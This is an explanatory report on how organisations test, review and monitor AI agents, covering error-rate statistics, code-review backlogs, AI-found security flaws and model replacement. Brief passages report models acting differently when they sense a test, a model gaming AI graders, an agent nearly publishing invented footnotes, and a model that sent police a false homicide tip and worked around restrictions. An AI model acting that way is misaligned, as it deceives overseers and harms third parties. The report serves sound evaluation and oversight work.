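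The November results also depended heavily on the standard applied. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch AI would expect of a contractor, but not as well as it would expect of an employee. An organisation that normally buys such analyses from contractors could reasonably start using those models for this work.

Tests like this can change how an organisation works. Epoch AI dropped one chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A law firm or a hospital could apply the same method to its own tasks, though it could not use Epoch AI's scores.

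### Choosing cases and defining acceptable work

The manufacturer has an advantage over Epoch AI because it has an archive of 10,000 invoices from last year and a record of what it paid on each. It should draw its test cases at random from that archive, because staff who pick cases by hand tend to choose typical ones or well-known failures, and neither selection can be used to estimate the overall error rate.

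Because large invoices are only a tenth of the total but account for most of the money, the company should sample large and small invoices separately, instead of drawing one plain random sample, and report an error rate for each. It should also add a few made-up cases that last year's archive may not contain, such as a duplicate invoice, a missing order number or hidden instructions to change a bank account. These cases test whether the agent handles known dangers, but the company should leave them out of the error rates because nobody knows how often those dangers occur.

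The engineers need some cases to work with while they improve the harness, but they must not see the rest until the final test. If they adjust an instruction until the agent passes a particular invoice, that pass is then only weak evidence that the agent will handle the next one correctly.

Acceptable work is fairly simple to define for invoices, since each one needs the right supplier, amount and account, and must be paid only once. But the records will contain some of the clerks' mistakes. If clerks got one payment in 500 wrong, an agent that paid every invoice correctly would differ from the records on one in 500. Somebody has to check each difference before counting it against the agent.

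People who know the work have to set the standard for a letter refusing an insurance claim. A useful rubric separates faults that fail the letter outright, such as citing the wrong policy, from faults that only lower its quality, such as a clumsy sentence. Averaging the rubric items hides that difference, since a letter could meet nine out of ten and still be unusable because it is wrong about whether the customer is covered.

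The standard should also cover the agent's effects on the people around it, such as how long a clerk needs to check its work. Researchers often leave this out. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) reviewed published work on evaluating agents and found that 83 per cent of it covered technical performance, 30 per cent covered human-centred measures and only 15 per cent covered both.

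### Choosing graders and checking them

A program, an expert or a second AI model can grade the agent's work. For invoices, a program can compare the agent's payment with the correct one at almost no cost. Experts can judge open-ended work such as letters, but they are slow and expensive. A second AI model can apply the rubric quickly and cheaply, but it makes errors of its own. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, says that existing model graders are biased and often disagree with experts, particularly in specialised scientific fields and where safety is at stake. The report compares five ways of getting a model to apply a rubric, including one that splits the rubric into separate criteria.

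Experts disagree too, so the organisation should have two of them grade the same cases independently before it treats either one's judgement as the truth. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when failures are rare. If 98 per cent of letters are fine, a grader that passes everything will agree with a careful expert 98 per cent of the time, but its kappa is 0 and it catches no bad letters.

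The organisation can check a model grader by giving it cases that experts have already graded, with plenty of failures among them. This yields a catch rate, the share of bad cases it flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of good cases it flags by mistake. The two rates make it possible to correct the grader's results:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

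For example, a grader that catches 75 per cent of bad letters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones might flag 2.48 per cent of a large batch. The corrected failure rate is (0.0248 − 0.01) ÷ (0.75 − 0.01), or 2 per cent. The correction works only if the grader makes mistakes on the new letters about as often as it did on the letters the experts graded.

An AI grader may be unreliable when the system under test is good at pleasing graders. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader rates highly, whether or not the user wanted it (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). That is one writer's impression, but it fits with Hong's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work. An organisation should at least use a different model for grading than the one being tested, and have a person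 regularly check a random sample of the cases the grader passed.

### Testing the whole system

The test has to cover the whole production system: the model, the harness, the permissions and the checks that follow. The manufacturer can build a copy of its accounts system with real orders and no connection to the bank, then let the agent work through old invoices in it. If staff only pasted invoices into a chat window, the test would miss many likely failures, such as a search that returns the wrong order.

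Running the first full test on live systems would be unwise. In the February trial at Epoch AI, an agent that was supposed only to copy an article into the publishing system moved the cursor over the publish button. The draft contained invented footnotes, and the newsletter had more than 10,000 subscribers. The researcher stepped in and the article was not published, but an agent without permission to publish would not have posed this risk.

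After testing the agent on the copy, the company has it process new invoices alongside the clerks, but only lets it propose payments. The clerks pay as usual, and the company compares their payments with the agent's proposals. This catches problems that don't appear in archived invoices, such as a supplier changing its invoice format last week.

The company needs to decide what result is good enough before it sees any results, because a team that has spent six months on an agent will probably accept any score. The cost of errors gives a starting point. The earlier example assumed 10,000 invoices a year averaging $5,000, and existing checks that miss a fifth of the errors, so the yearly loss is $10 million multiplied by the agent's error rate. To match the clerks' assumed loss of $15,000 a year, the agent would need an error rate of 0.15 per cent, or about one invoice in 670.

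### How many trials are enough

An agent that passes 100 test cases without a mistake may still make mistakes. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

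upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A hundred trials without a mistake show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent. To show that it is below one in 1,000, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 such trials, nearly a third of a year's invoices. If the agent makes any mistakes during the test, the manufacturer needs more trials.

| Failures found | Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
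|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 10,500 |

If the company requires 3,000 trials without a failure, it will also reject many good agents. An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 invoices, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance. The company can reduce this problem by planning a longer test that allows a few failures. It can't just repeat the short test until the agent passes, because even an agent that fails once in 1,000 will pass eventually.

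Tighter permissions reduce the number of trials needed. If the agent can pay only invoices under $1,000 without approval, the yearly loss on them is $540,000 times the error rate. After 300 trials without an error, the upper bound on that rate is 1 per cent, which limits the loss to $5,400 a year. The manufacturer might accept that and begin, then use the results from live payments to decide whether to raise the limit. At 9,000 small invoices a year, collecting 3,000 results would take four months, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

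Testing the agent and the checks separately also reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices without a mistake, which gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on its error rate. The company then plants 100 faulty payments among ordinary ones and its checks catch them all, so they probably miss no more than 3 per cent. Multiplying the two bounds gives fewer than one payment in 11,000 that is wrong and goes undetected. Showing that directly would take about 33,000 clean trials. Testing separately is a little less certain, because both bounds have to hold, and it assumes that the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the agent's own.

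### When the calculation misleads

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the agent will handle. In a simple random sample of 3,000 invoices, about 300 would be large. If the agent got all 3,000 right, the overall result would look excellent, mainly because most of the invoices are small. The upper bound for large invoices alone would still be 1 per cent, and an error rate that high would cost the manufacturer about $95,000 a year.

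It also assumes that the errors are independent. But mistakes over an invoice format come in batches, so 50 invoices from one supplier may tell the company little more than one does. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this:

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of cases in each group and r measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For example, 3,000 invoices might include 50 from each of 60 suppliers. If r is 0.2, they give as much information as about 280 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. If r is 1, they give only as much as 60 trials, and the bound is 5 per cent. The company would learn more from a few invoices from every supplier than from many invoices from its largest ones.

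An imperfect grader also weakens the result. If the grader catches only three quarters of failures, 3,000 trials with nothing flagged support an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 750 rather than one in 1,000.

Unlike ordinary software, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Some frontier models have written in the middle of a safety test that the situation looked staged. In the manufacturer's test, the signs could include an invoice from "Test Supplier Ltd", a date two years in the past or a bank connection that always returns "OK". If an agent is more careful in tests than in production, it will fail more often in production than the test predicts, and more trials of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

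The best protection is to make the test hard to distinguish from ordinary work. The period when the agent proposes payments on new invoices is close to ordinary work because the documents are real and current. The company can compare the agent's error rate in that period with its rate on the archive. A large difference would be a reason to delay, whether it arose because the agent recognised the test or for another reason, such as a change in the invoices.

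### What organisations do in practice

Few organisations test this thoroughly. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or in a pilot, and surveyed people working on 86 such systems. In the survey, 74 per cent relied mainly on human judgement to evaluate their agents. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 75 per cent had no formal set of test cases and instead used experts' comments or A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions.

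Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. The researchers recruited some participants through professional contacts and at events for people who build agents, so the sample probably over-represents skilled teams, and a typical firm may well do less testing.

Human judgement in this setting usually means checking the agent's work as it comes out. This protects the individual customer, but it produces an error rate only if the checkers record what they find. The teams seem to have compensated for weak tests by limiting what their agents could do. In 68 per cent of systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Interviewees also described starting with their own employees as users, because mistakes did less harm there and supervision was easier. These limits are a sensible approach when reliability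 is unproven, given how many trials it takes to prove it.

A newer survey suggests that companies whose main product is AI have similar trouble. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 of them and found that 19 left testing to developers as a side task, 7 had no explicit criteria for good work, and 17 had low confidence that a model update would improve their product. Leaving testing to developers is a weakness because the person who wrote the instructions is also the most likely to accept a doubtful answer.

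### What banks and European deployers must do

American banks have had official guidance on testing quantitative models since 2011. It calls for validation, a check on whether a model is sound and performs as intended. In April 2026, three agencies that supervise banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, jointly replaced the guidance. The new version, set out in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers the development, testing, validation and monitoring of models, including those a bank buys from a vendor. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

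The guidance excludes ordinary rule-based software, as well as generative AI and agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Goldman Sachs is well above the $30 billion mark, but its plan to combine Claude agents with rule-based systems for trade accounting probably falls entirely outside the guidance. In April the agencies said they would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

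The guidance is not binding even for the models it does cover, and the OCC says that failing to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. A bank can still get into trouble over a badly tested agent. The consulting firm KPMG (2026) notes that supervisors may criticise poor risk management linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. An opinion article in American Banker complains that the guidance leaves bankers to work out for themselves how to handle agents. A cautious bank could apply the old habits to agents anyway, in particular by having each agent tested by people who did not build it.

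The European Union's AI Act instead sets duties according to what an organisation uses AI for. Its "high-risk" uses include screening job applicants, judging whether a person should get credit, and pricing life and health insurance. Paying a company's suppliers is not among them. An organisation that uses a high-risk system, called a deployer, must follow the supplier's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit or for life and health insurance, must also assess the effects on people's rights before using the system.

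None of these duties requires a deployer to measure the system's error rate before using it. The Act instead requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, so a company that uses another company's model to build its own agent for screening job applicants is likely to count as one and take on the heavier duties.

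The Act originally set the high-risk rules to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The date that binds a deployer depends on that amendment, so a company planning a project should check the text in force.

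### Who can afford to test

The cost of a test depends more on how it is graded than on the organisation's size. A program can compare 3,000 invoice payments with the records in minutes, and staff then check only the mismatches. If a person spent five minutes grading each payment, the work would take 250 hours and cost $10,000 at $40 an hour, as much as the manufacturer expected its agent to lose in a year. An insurer whose experts need 20 minutes to grade each letter would spend 1,000 hours on 3,000 letters. Running the agent for 3,000 trials would add about $80,000 at the $26.54 per task that O'Shei reports for Fable 5.2, though only long and difficult tasks would come close to that price.

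A large company can spread these costs over millions of cases, but a small one needs just as many trials to establish the same error rate and may not have enough cases. A firm with 300 invoices a year would need ten years of invoices to show an error rate below one in 1,000. It would do better to test 30 or 40 invoices, which is enough to expose an agent that is wrong one time in ten, and have somebody approve every payment, since 300 a year are few enough for a person to check properly.

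Even a small test is better than a benchmark score for deciding whether to continue. The researcher at Epoch AI who tried the three tasks in February needed only 30 minutes to an hour on each to see that the results were unusable. A test this small can't show that an agent is safe, but it can keep a firm from spending six months on a project with no prospect of success. A firm that rejects a tool this way should try again with later models, because the result can change, as Epoch AI's chart-making task shows.

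Outside evaluators' published results help a firm choose two or three models to test on its own tasks, provided that it reads more than one set. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* found no overall winner in independent tests of those two models, which came out two days apart at the same price. Benchmarks also vary in quality. Epoch AI examined eight in October. It verified one, judged three flawed, and could not reach a verdict on the other four because too little about them had been disclosed.

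A company that sells an invoice agent to hundreds of small firms could test it on cases from all of them, which no single customer could do. Customers would then need to check only what is specific to them, such as their suppliers and approval rules. The seller has a reason to report good results, so customers should ask how it chose the cases and who graded them, or press for an independent tester.

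An independent tester working inside one organisation can supply statistical skill and a fresh eye, which are valuable when the alternative is a developer testing the system in a few spare hours. The tester still needs access to confidential data, in order to use the organisation's real cases, and needs staff to explain which mistakes matter. An outsider could find that the manufacturer's agent pays one supplier two days late, but only the accounts department would know that this supplier stops deliveries when a payment is late.

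## Reviewing AI work at the rate it is produced

A test before release estimates how often an agent goes wrong, but somebody still has to check its work once it is in use. Agents can produce work much faster than people can check it. The best-measured example is software development, where programmers have long reviewed each other's work. One programmer proposes a change to the code, and a colleague reads it and either asks for corrections or approves it. Once approved, the change merges, meaning it becomes part of the main program.

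### How the backlog grows

Suppose a company's programmers and their coding agents propose 120 changes a day, and its reviewers can properly check 80.

backlog = (changes proposed per day − changes reviewed per day) × number of days

The company produces 120 changes a day and can review 80, so the backlog grows by 40 a day and reaches 400 after ten working days. A change proposed at that point waits five days while reviewers work through the 400 ahead of it. If the agents then double the company's output to 240 changes a day, the backlog grows by 160 a day, four times as fast. Raising review capacity to match output stops the growth but does not clear the backlog. At the original output of 120 changes a day, the company would need to review 140 a day to clear a backlog of 400 in 20 days.

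Queues form even when reviewers have enough time on average, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random review times, the average number of changes waiting or under review is u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. That gives four changes at 80 per cent of capacity and 19 at 95 per cent.

Few companies would let changes wait for weeks. Ten reviewers who each check eight changes a day can get through all 120 by checking 12 each, but they then have a third less time for each change. The backlog disappears from the company's records, although the company still has too few reviewers to check every change as carefully as before.

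### Producing less or reviewing less

The company could limit its agents to 80 changes a day, which would protect review quality but give up a third of the output. A milder version is to make authors do more work before they ask for a review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 others for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. When asked to pick the two most helpful practices they had seen, apart from using AI to review, 27 per cent chose having authors check their own changes first and 26 per cent chose telling reviewers more about what the author intended.

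Reviewers could also check a random sample, such as 12 of the 120 changes each day. This takes little time and gives a fair estimate of how often the agents go wrong. It also catches repeated mistakes fairly soon. If an agent makes the same mistake 22 times, the sample has a 90 per cent chance of including it at least once (1 − 0.9²²). But sampling misses about nine in ten one-off mistakes, so it suits work in which a single mistake does little harm.

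Reviewing the riskiest changes first leaves fewer serious faults unread for the same review time. Suppose 30 of the 120 changes affect payments or customer data, and 4 per cent of those contain a serious fault, compared with 0.5 per cent of the other 90. That makes an average of 1.65 serious faults a day. If reviewers pick 80 changes at random, they leave an average of 0.55 serious faults a day unread. If they read all 30 risky changes and 50 of the others, they leave an average of 0.2.

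Somebody has to recognise the risky changes, and they may miss some. If six of the 30 are wrongly sorted as safe, the number of unread faults rises to about 0.29 a day. That is still well below 0.55, but the missed faults may be the worst ones. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but would have broken how people viewed their email almost all of the time. The team realised this only after the change had merged. Reviewing a small random sample of the "safe" changes would at least show how well the sorting works.

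### What happened when software teams produced more

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer merged. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

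The company coped mainly by moving review to AI tools.

| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

People still reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before, because the total had grown so much. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11), assuming the shares and totals cover the same periods. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

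He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow a merged AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change, and neither measure captures service outages or code that is hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code, where AI helped most.

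Other studies have found some loss of quality. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98 per cent more changes, but review time was 91 per cent longer, the average change was 154 per cent larger and bug counts were 9 per cent higher. Bugs rose much less than changes did, so known bugs per change must have fallen. The code may have been better, or reviewers and users may just have found a smaller share of the bugs.

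Google's research group DORA surveys software professionals every year about how fast they deliver software and how often releases cause problems. In the 2025 survey, AI no longer slowed delivery as it had the year before, but releases were still less stable, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. The survey report, *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), also found that 30 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in AI-generated code. DORA's 2026 report, based on 1,110 written answers from Google engineers, again linked greater use of AI to both higher output and more instability, according to *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026). DORA's findings rest on people's own accounts of their work, whereas He and colleagues used records of the changes themselves. This difference may explain part of the disagreement.

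Results on delay also conflict. After adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviews involving AI agents were associated with shorter delays in projects that had adopted AI gradually or had adopted agents rapidly, but with longer delays in projects that had rapidly adopted the language models that preceded agents. The evidence that reviewers have more work is much stronger than the evidence on how this affects quality or speed.

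### Attention and skill

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56 per cent of respondents said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since programmers began writing code with AI, while 22 per cent said it had become easier. More than half felt more mentally drained by reviewing, and 35 per cent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. One interviewee said that colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review". Only about 9 per cent of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But the results are consistent with the rise in approvals without comment at the company He and colleagues studied, and with the earlier finding that Claude Code users refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

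Loss of skill is harder to establish. Programmers have traditionally learned from one another through review. Half of the respondents said review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, while 28 per cent disagreed. Sixty-two per cent said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, and respondents also reported that authors were more often unable to explain their own changes. They were almost evenly split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up an understanding of the code. These findings are all based on opinion, as the researchers did not test anyone's skill.

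The responses can also be read more hopefully. Most respondents (71 per cent) said they now concentrated more on design and purpose, which is a better use of an expert's time, partly because AI tools clear up small errors before a person looks. But people have usually learned to judge designs through reading a lot of code. Only 8 per cent of respondents had done all their reviewing since AI-written code arrived, too few to show whether newcomers will acquire the same knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal's theory gives a reason to worry, since it holds that judging anything new depends on existing knowledge. A company could test this itself by planting a few known faults every quarter and recording how many its reviewers catch.

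### Whether automated checking can keep up

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can serve every purpose of review at least as well as people, for less money. It also argues that keeping a person as the gatekeeper is unsustainable, because the queue grows with the agents' output until review becomes a formality. This fits what happened at the company He and colleagues studied. Anthropic's experiment gives some support to the claim that agents can review as well as people, since auto mode stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did.

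Experience with AI reviewers so far is mixed. Of the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues, 78 per cent said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 per cent said it had made them faster. Yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up, and if anything slightly harder, probably because overloaded people are more likely to turn to AI. And 54 per cent said that AI comments missed at least one important problem at least half the time. Supporters of full automation could reply that these developers still had to read and confirm what the AI wrote, so human review still limited the pace.

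*The Specification as Quality Gate* makes a deeper objection, which is that a model reviewing another model's work may share its blind spots. A simple formula shows why this matters:

faults remaining = faults produced × share the first check misses × share of those the second check also misses

If the agents produce 2.4 faults a day and an AI reviewer misses 20 per cent, about 0.48 a day remain. A second reviewer that also misses 20 per cent would cut this to about 0.1 if its misses were independent of the first reviewer's. If it misses exactly the same faults, 0.48 a day still remain. Using a different model for the second review, or giving the second reviewer different information, should help, but only a test on known faults can show how much.

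Ordinary software tests avoid some of these problems. For example, a test can give an invoice program a duplicate invoice and check that the program doesn't pay it twice. Such a test takes almost no effort to run on every change, and it gives the same result each time on the same code. But tests find only the faults somebody thought of. If an agent misunderstands a rule about discounts and writes both the code and its test, the faulty code will pass.

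Automated checking can therefore grow with output, but people have to measure how much it misses. The sample they need for this barely depends on total output. If reviewers find no faults in a random sample of 300 changes that passed the automated checks, the fault rate among all such changes is probably below 1 per cent by the 3 ÷ n rule, whether the agents produced 3,000 of them or 300,000. A company that can tolerate that rate does not need more reviewers as output grows, but one that has to stop every serious fault still does, unless its automated checks get much better.

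### Finding security flaws faster than people can fix them

An automated checker that works well also creates work for the people who must act on its findings. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could exploit. About 50 partner organisations search their own software with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also searches open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says the limit on software security has moved from finding vulnerabilities to verifying and patching them.

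The company publishes a running count for open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The stages overlap only partly, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. On 22 May, 164 days earlier, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. Over that period, Anthropic's net total of reports rose by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three a day.

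In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: its policy normally allows maintainers 90 days, it cannot see every patch, and many maintainers are overloaded. The 90-day allowance no longer explains much, because even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about six in ten of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

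Organisations that repair their own code have been much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, a product that scans their code, patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. These organisations have a higher capacity to absorb such findings because they have paid staff who know the code and can release a fix without negotiating with outsiders.

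Critics have challenged Anthropic's figures. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing Receipts* counts 202 fixed findings in the company's public ledger after five months, fewer than the number withdrawn or marked as duplicates, and questions the claim that over 90 per cent of checked findings were real. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, objects that the company withholds the details others need to judge its data. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because the company had stopped counting many duplicates.

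Independent evidence comes from the project that maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) states that security reports arrived in May at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, and that their quality was much higher than before. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found one completely wrong.

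This helps to settle the argument over accuracy. The scanner found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, or 91 per cent, close to the rate that Anthropic reports. But only 11 per cent of the 45 were vulnerabilities by curl's standard, which the project had recently raised. Somebody had to read each long report to identify them, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed when the post appeared. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix.

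Ignoring such reports would be dangerous. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the curl release planned for 14 October would fix 22 vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee using the company's scanner had found the worst of them, which could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The maintainers have had to ration their attention in other ways. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg, who leads the project, judged the break a success, though he could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited. Since 26 October they have handled less serious vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders can help, which also lets attackers see them earlier.

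The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows that a large project can repair far more than before. Its security list used to receive two or three reports a week and now receives five to ten a day, many of them duplicates (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*). Yet *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) reports that each release now fixes nearly 2,000 catalogued vulnerabilities, up from about 500. The kernel has brought in more maintainers to handle the reports, which most small projects cannot do.

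### Noticing when an agent has done something wrong

Review covers work an organisation expects to receive. An agent may also do something nobody expected, and then the harm depends on how soon somebody notices. An agent that makes one wrong payment each working day will have made five before a weekly check and about 20 before a monthly one.

Even a leading AI developer can be slow to notice what its model has done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), describes an automated test in which the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police, claiming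 to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms.

The police department said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic told the department about it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and noted that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Anthropic's report describes other unintended actions on outside systems, including some where models worked around restrictions. The company has switched off live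 internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

One incident cannot show how quickly Anthropic usually detects wrong actions, and the public knows about this one because the company disclosed it. But Anthropic built the model, designed the test and had access to its records, so it was better placed to notice a mistake than most organisations that deploy agents. On the other hand, a model that visits random websites is unusually hard to monitor, because almost any action could be part of its task.

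An agent with a narrow job is easier to watch. The manufacturer from the earlier examples could have a program compare the bank's list of payments with the approved invoices every evening. This check does not rely on the agent's own account, and it would reveal within a day any payment without an invoice. It would miss a payment that matches a forged invoice, so somebody would also have to confirm a few invoices with the suppliers.

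## Replacing one model with another

The manufacturer's tests, permissions and evening checks all concern an agent built on one model. The developer will release better models and eventually withdraw this one, and the company will then have to replace it. The amount of work depends on how often new models appear, how long old ones stay available and how closely the engineers have fitted the application to the old model.

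### How often developers release and retire models

The release interval is the time between the release of a frontier model and that of its successor. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.4 followed on 5 March 2026 (Vercel, *GPT 5.4 is now on AI Gateway*, 2026), and GPT-5.5 was out by 24 April, when Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) reviewed it. OpenAI released these four successors to GPT-5 in under nine months, about one every two months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, followed by Fable 5.1 and, on 9 November, Fable 5.2, an average of two and a half months apart.

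A company that always wants the best model from any developer has less time between replacements. The investor Tunguz (2026) estimates that a frontier model keeps its lead for about 41 days. In Epoch AI's list of models that set records on its Capabilities Index, the record changed hands every 72 days on average between September 2024 and April 2025. The two measures may differ, so the comparison is only a rough sign of acceleration.

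Developers retire models much more slowly than they release them. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists retirement dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was available for about 14 months, GPT-5 for about 16 and o3 for nearly 20.

| What the company wants | Time between swaps |
|---|---|
| The best model from any developer | About 41 days |
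| The newest model from one developer | 2 to 2½ months |
| The same model until its retirement | 14 to 20 months |

Anthropic's policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That is enough time for a simple swap, but a company that starts planning only after the notice may have trouble with a difficult swap.

Customers can also change models without meaning to. Each request to a developer's API names a model, either by an alias, which the developer may redirect to a newer version, or by the identifier of one fixed version. Using the fixed identifier is called pinning. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) explains the practice for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the manufacturer uses an alias, its invoice agent may be running on a model that nobody at the company has tested. Pinning prevents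 this until the developer retires the version.

A company can keep an open-weight model for as long as it likes by running its own copy. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run it.

### Why a swap takes weeks

Changing the model's name in the software is quick. Adding a new model used to take Zo Computer, an eight-person startup, an hour of coding and now takes a 30-second change of settings, according to a customer story from Vercel, whose software it uses. The 30 seconds cover only the connection to the model, but engineers have usually adjusted everything around that connection to work with the old model.

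The instructions are the most obvious example. *The GPT-5 Launch Broke the AI Internet*, by the software company Docker, describes how a prompt that had reliably produced structured data may suddenly get a conversational answer. If the manufacturer's old model returned an invoice total as "1200.00" and the new one writes "The total is $1,200", the accounts system would reject the entry, even though a person would hardly notice the difference.

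Differences in how models use tools are harder to spot. When an invoice has no order number, the old model may stop and ask, while the new one searches old emails and picks the most likely order. The engineers never wrote a rule against guessing because the old model didn't guess. Engineers also tend to add a test case whenever the agent makes a mistake, so over time the tests become good at finding the old model's mistakes but may miss the new one's.

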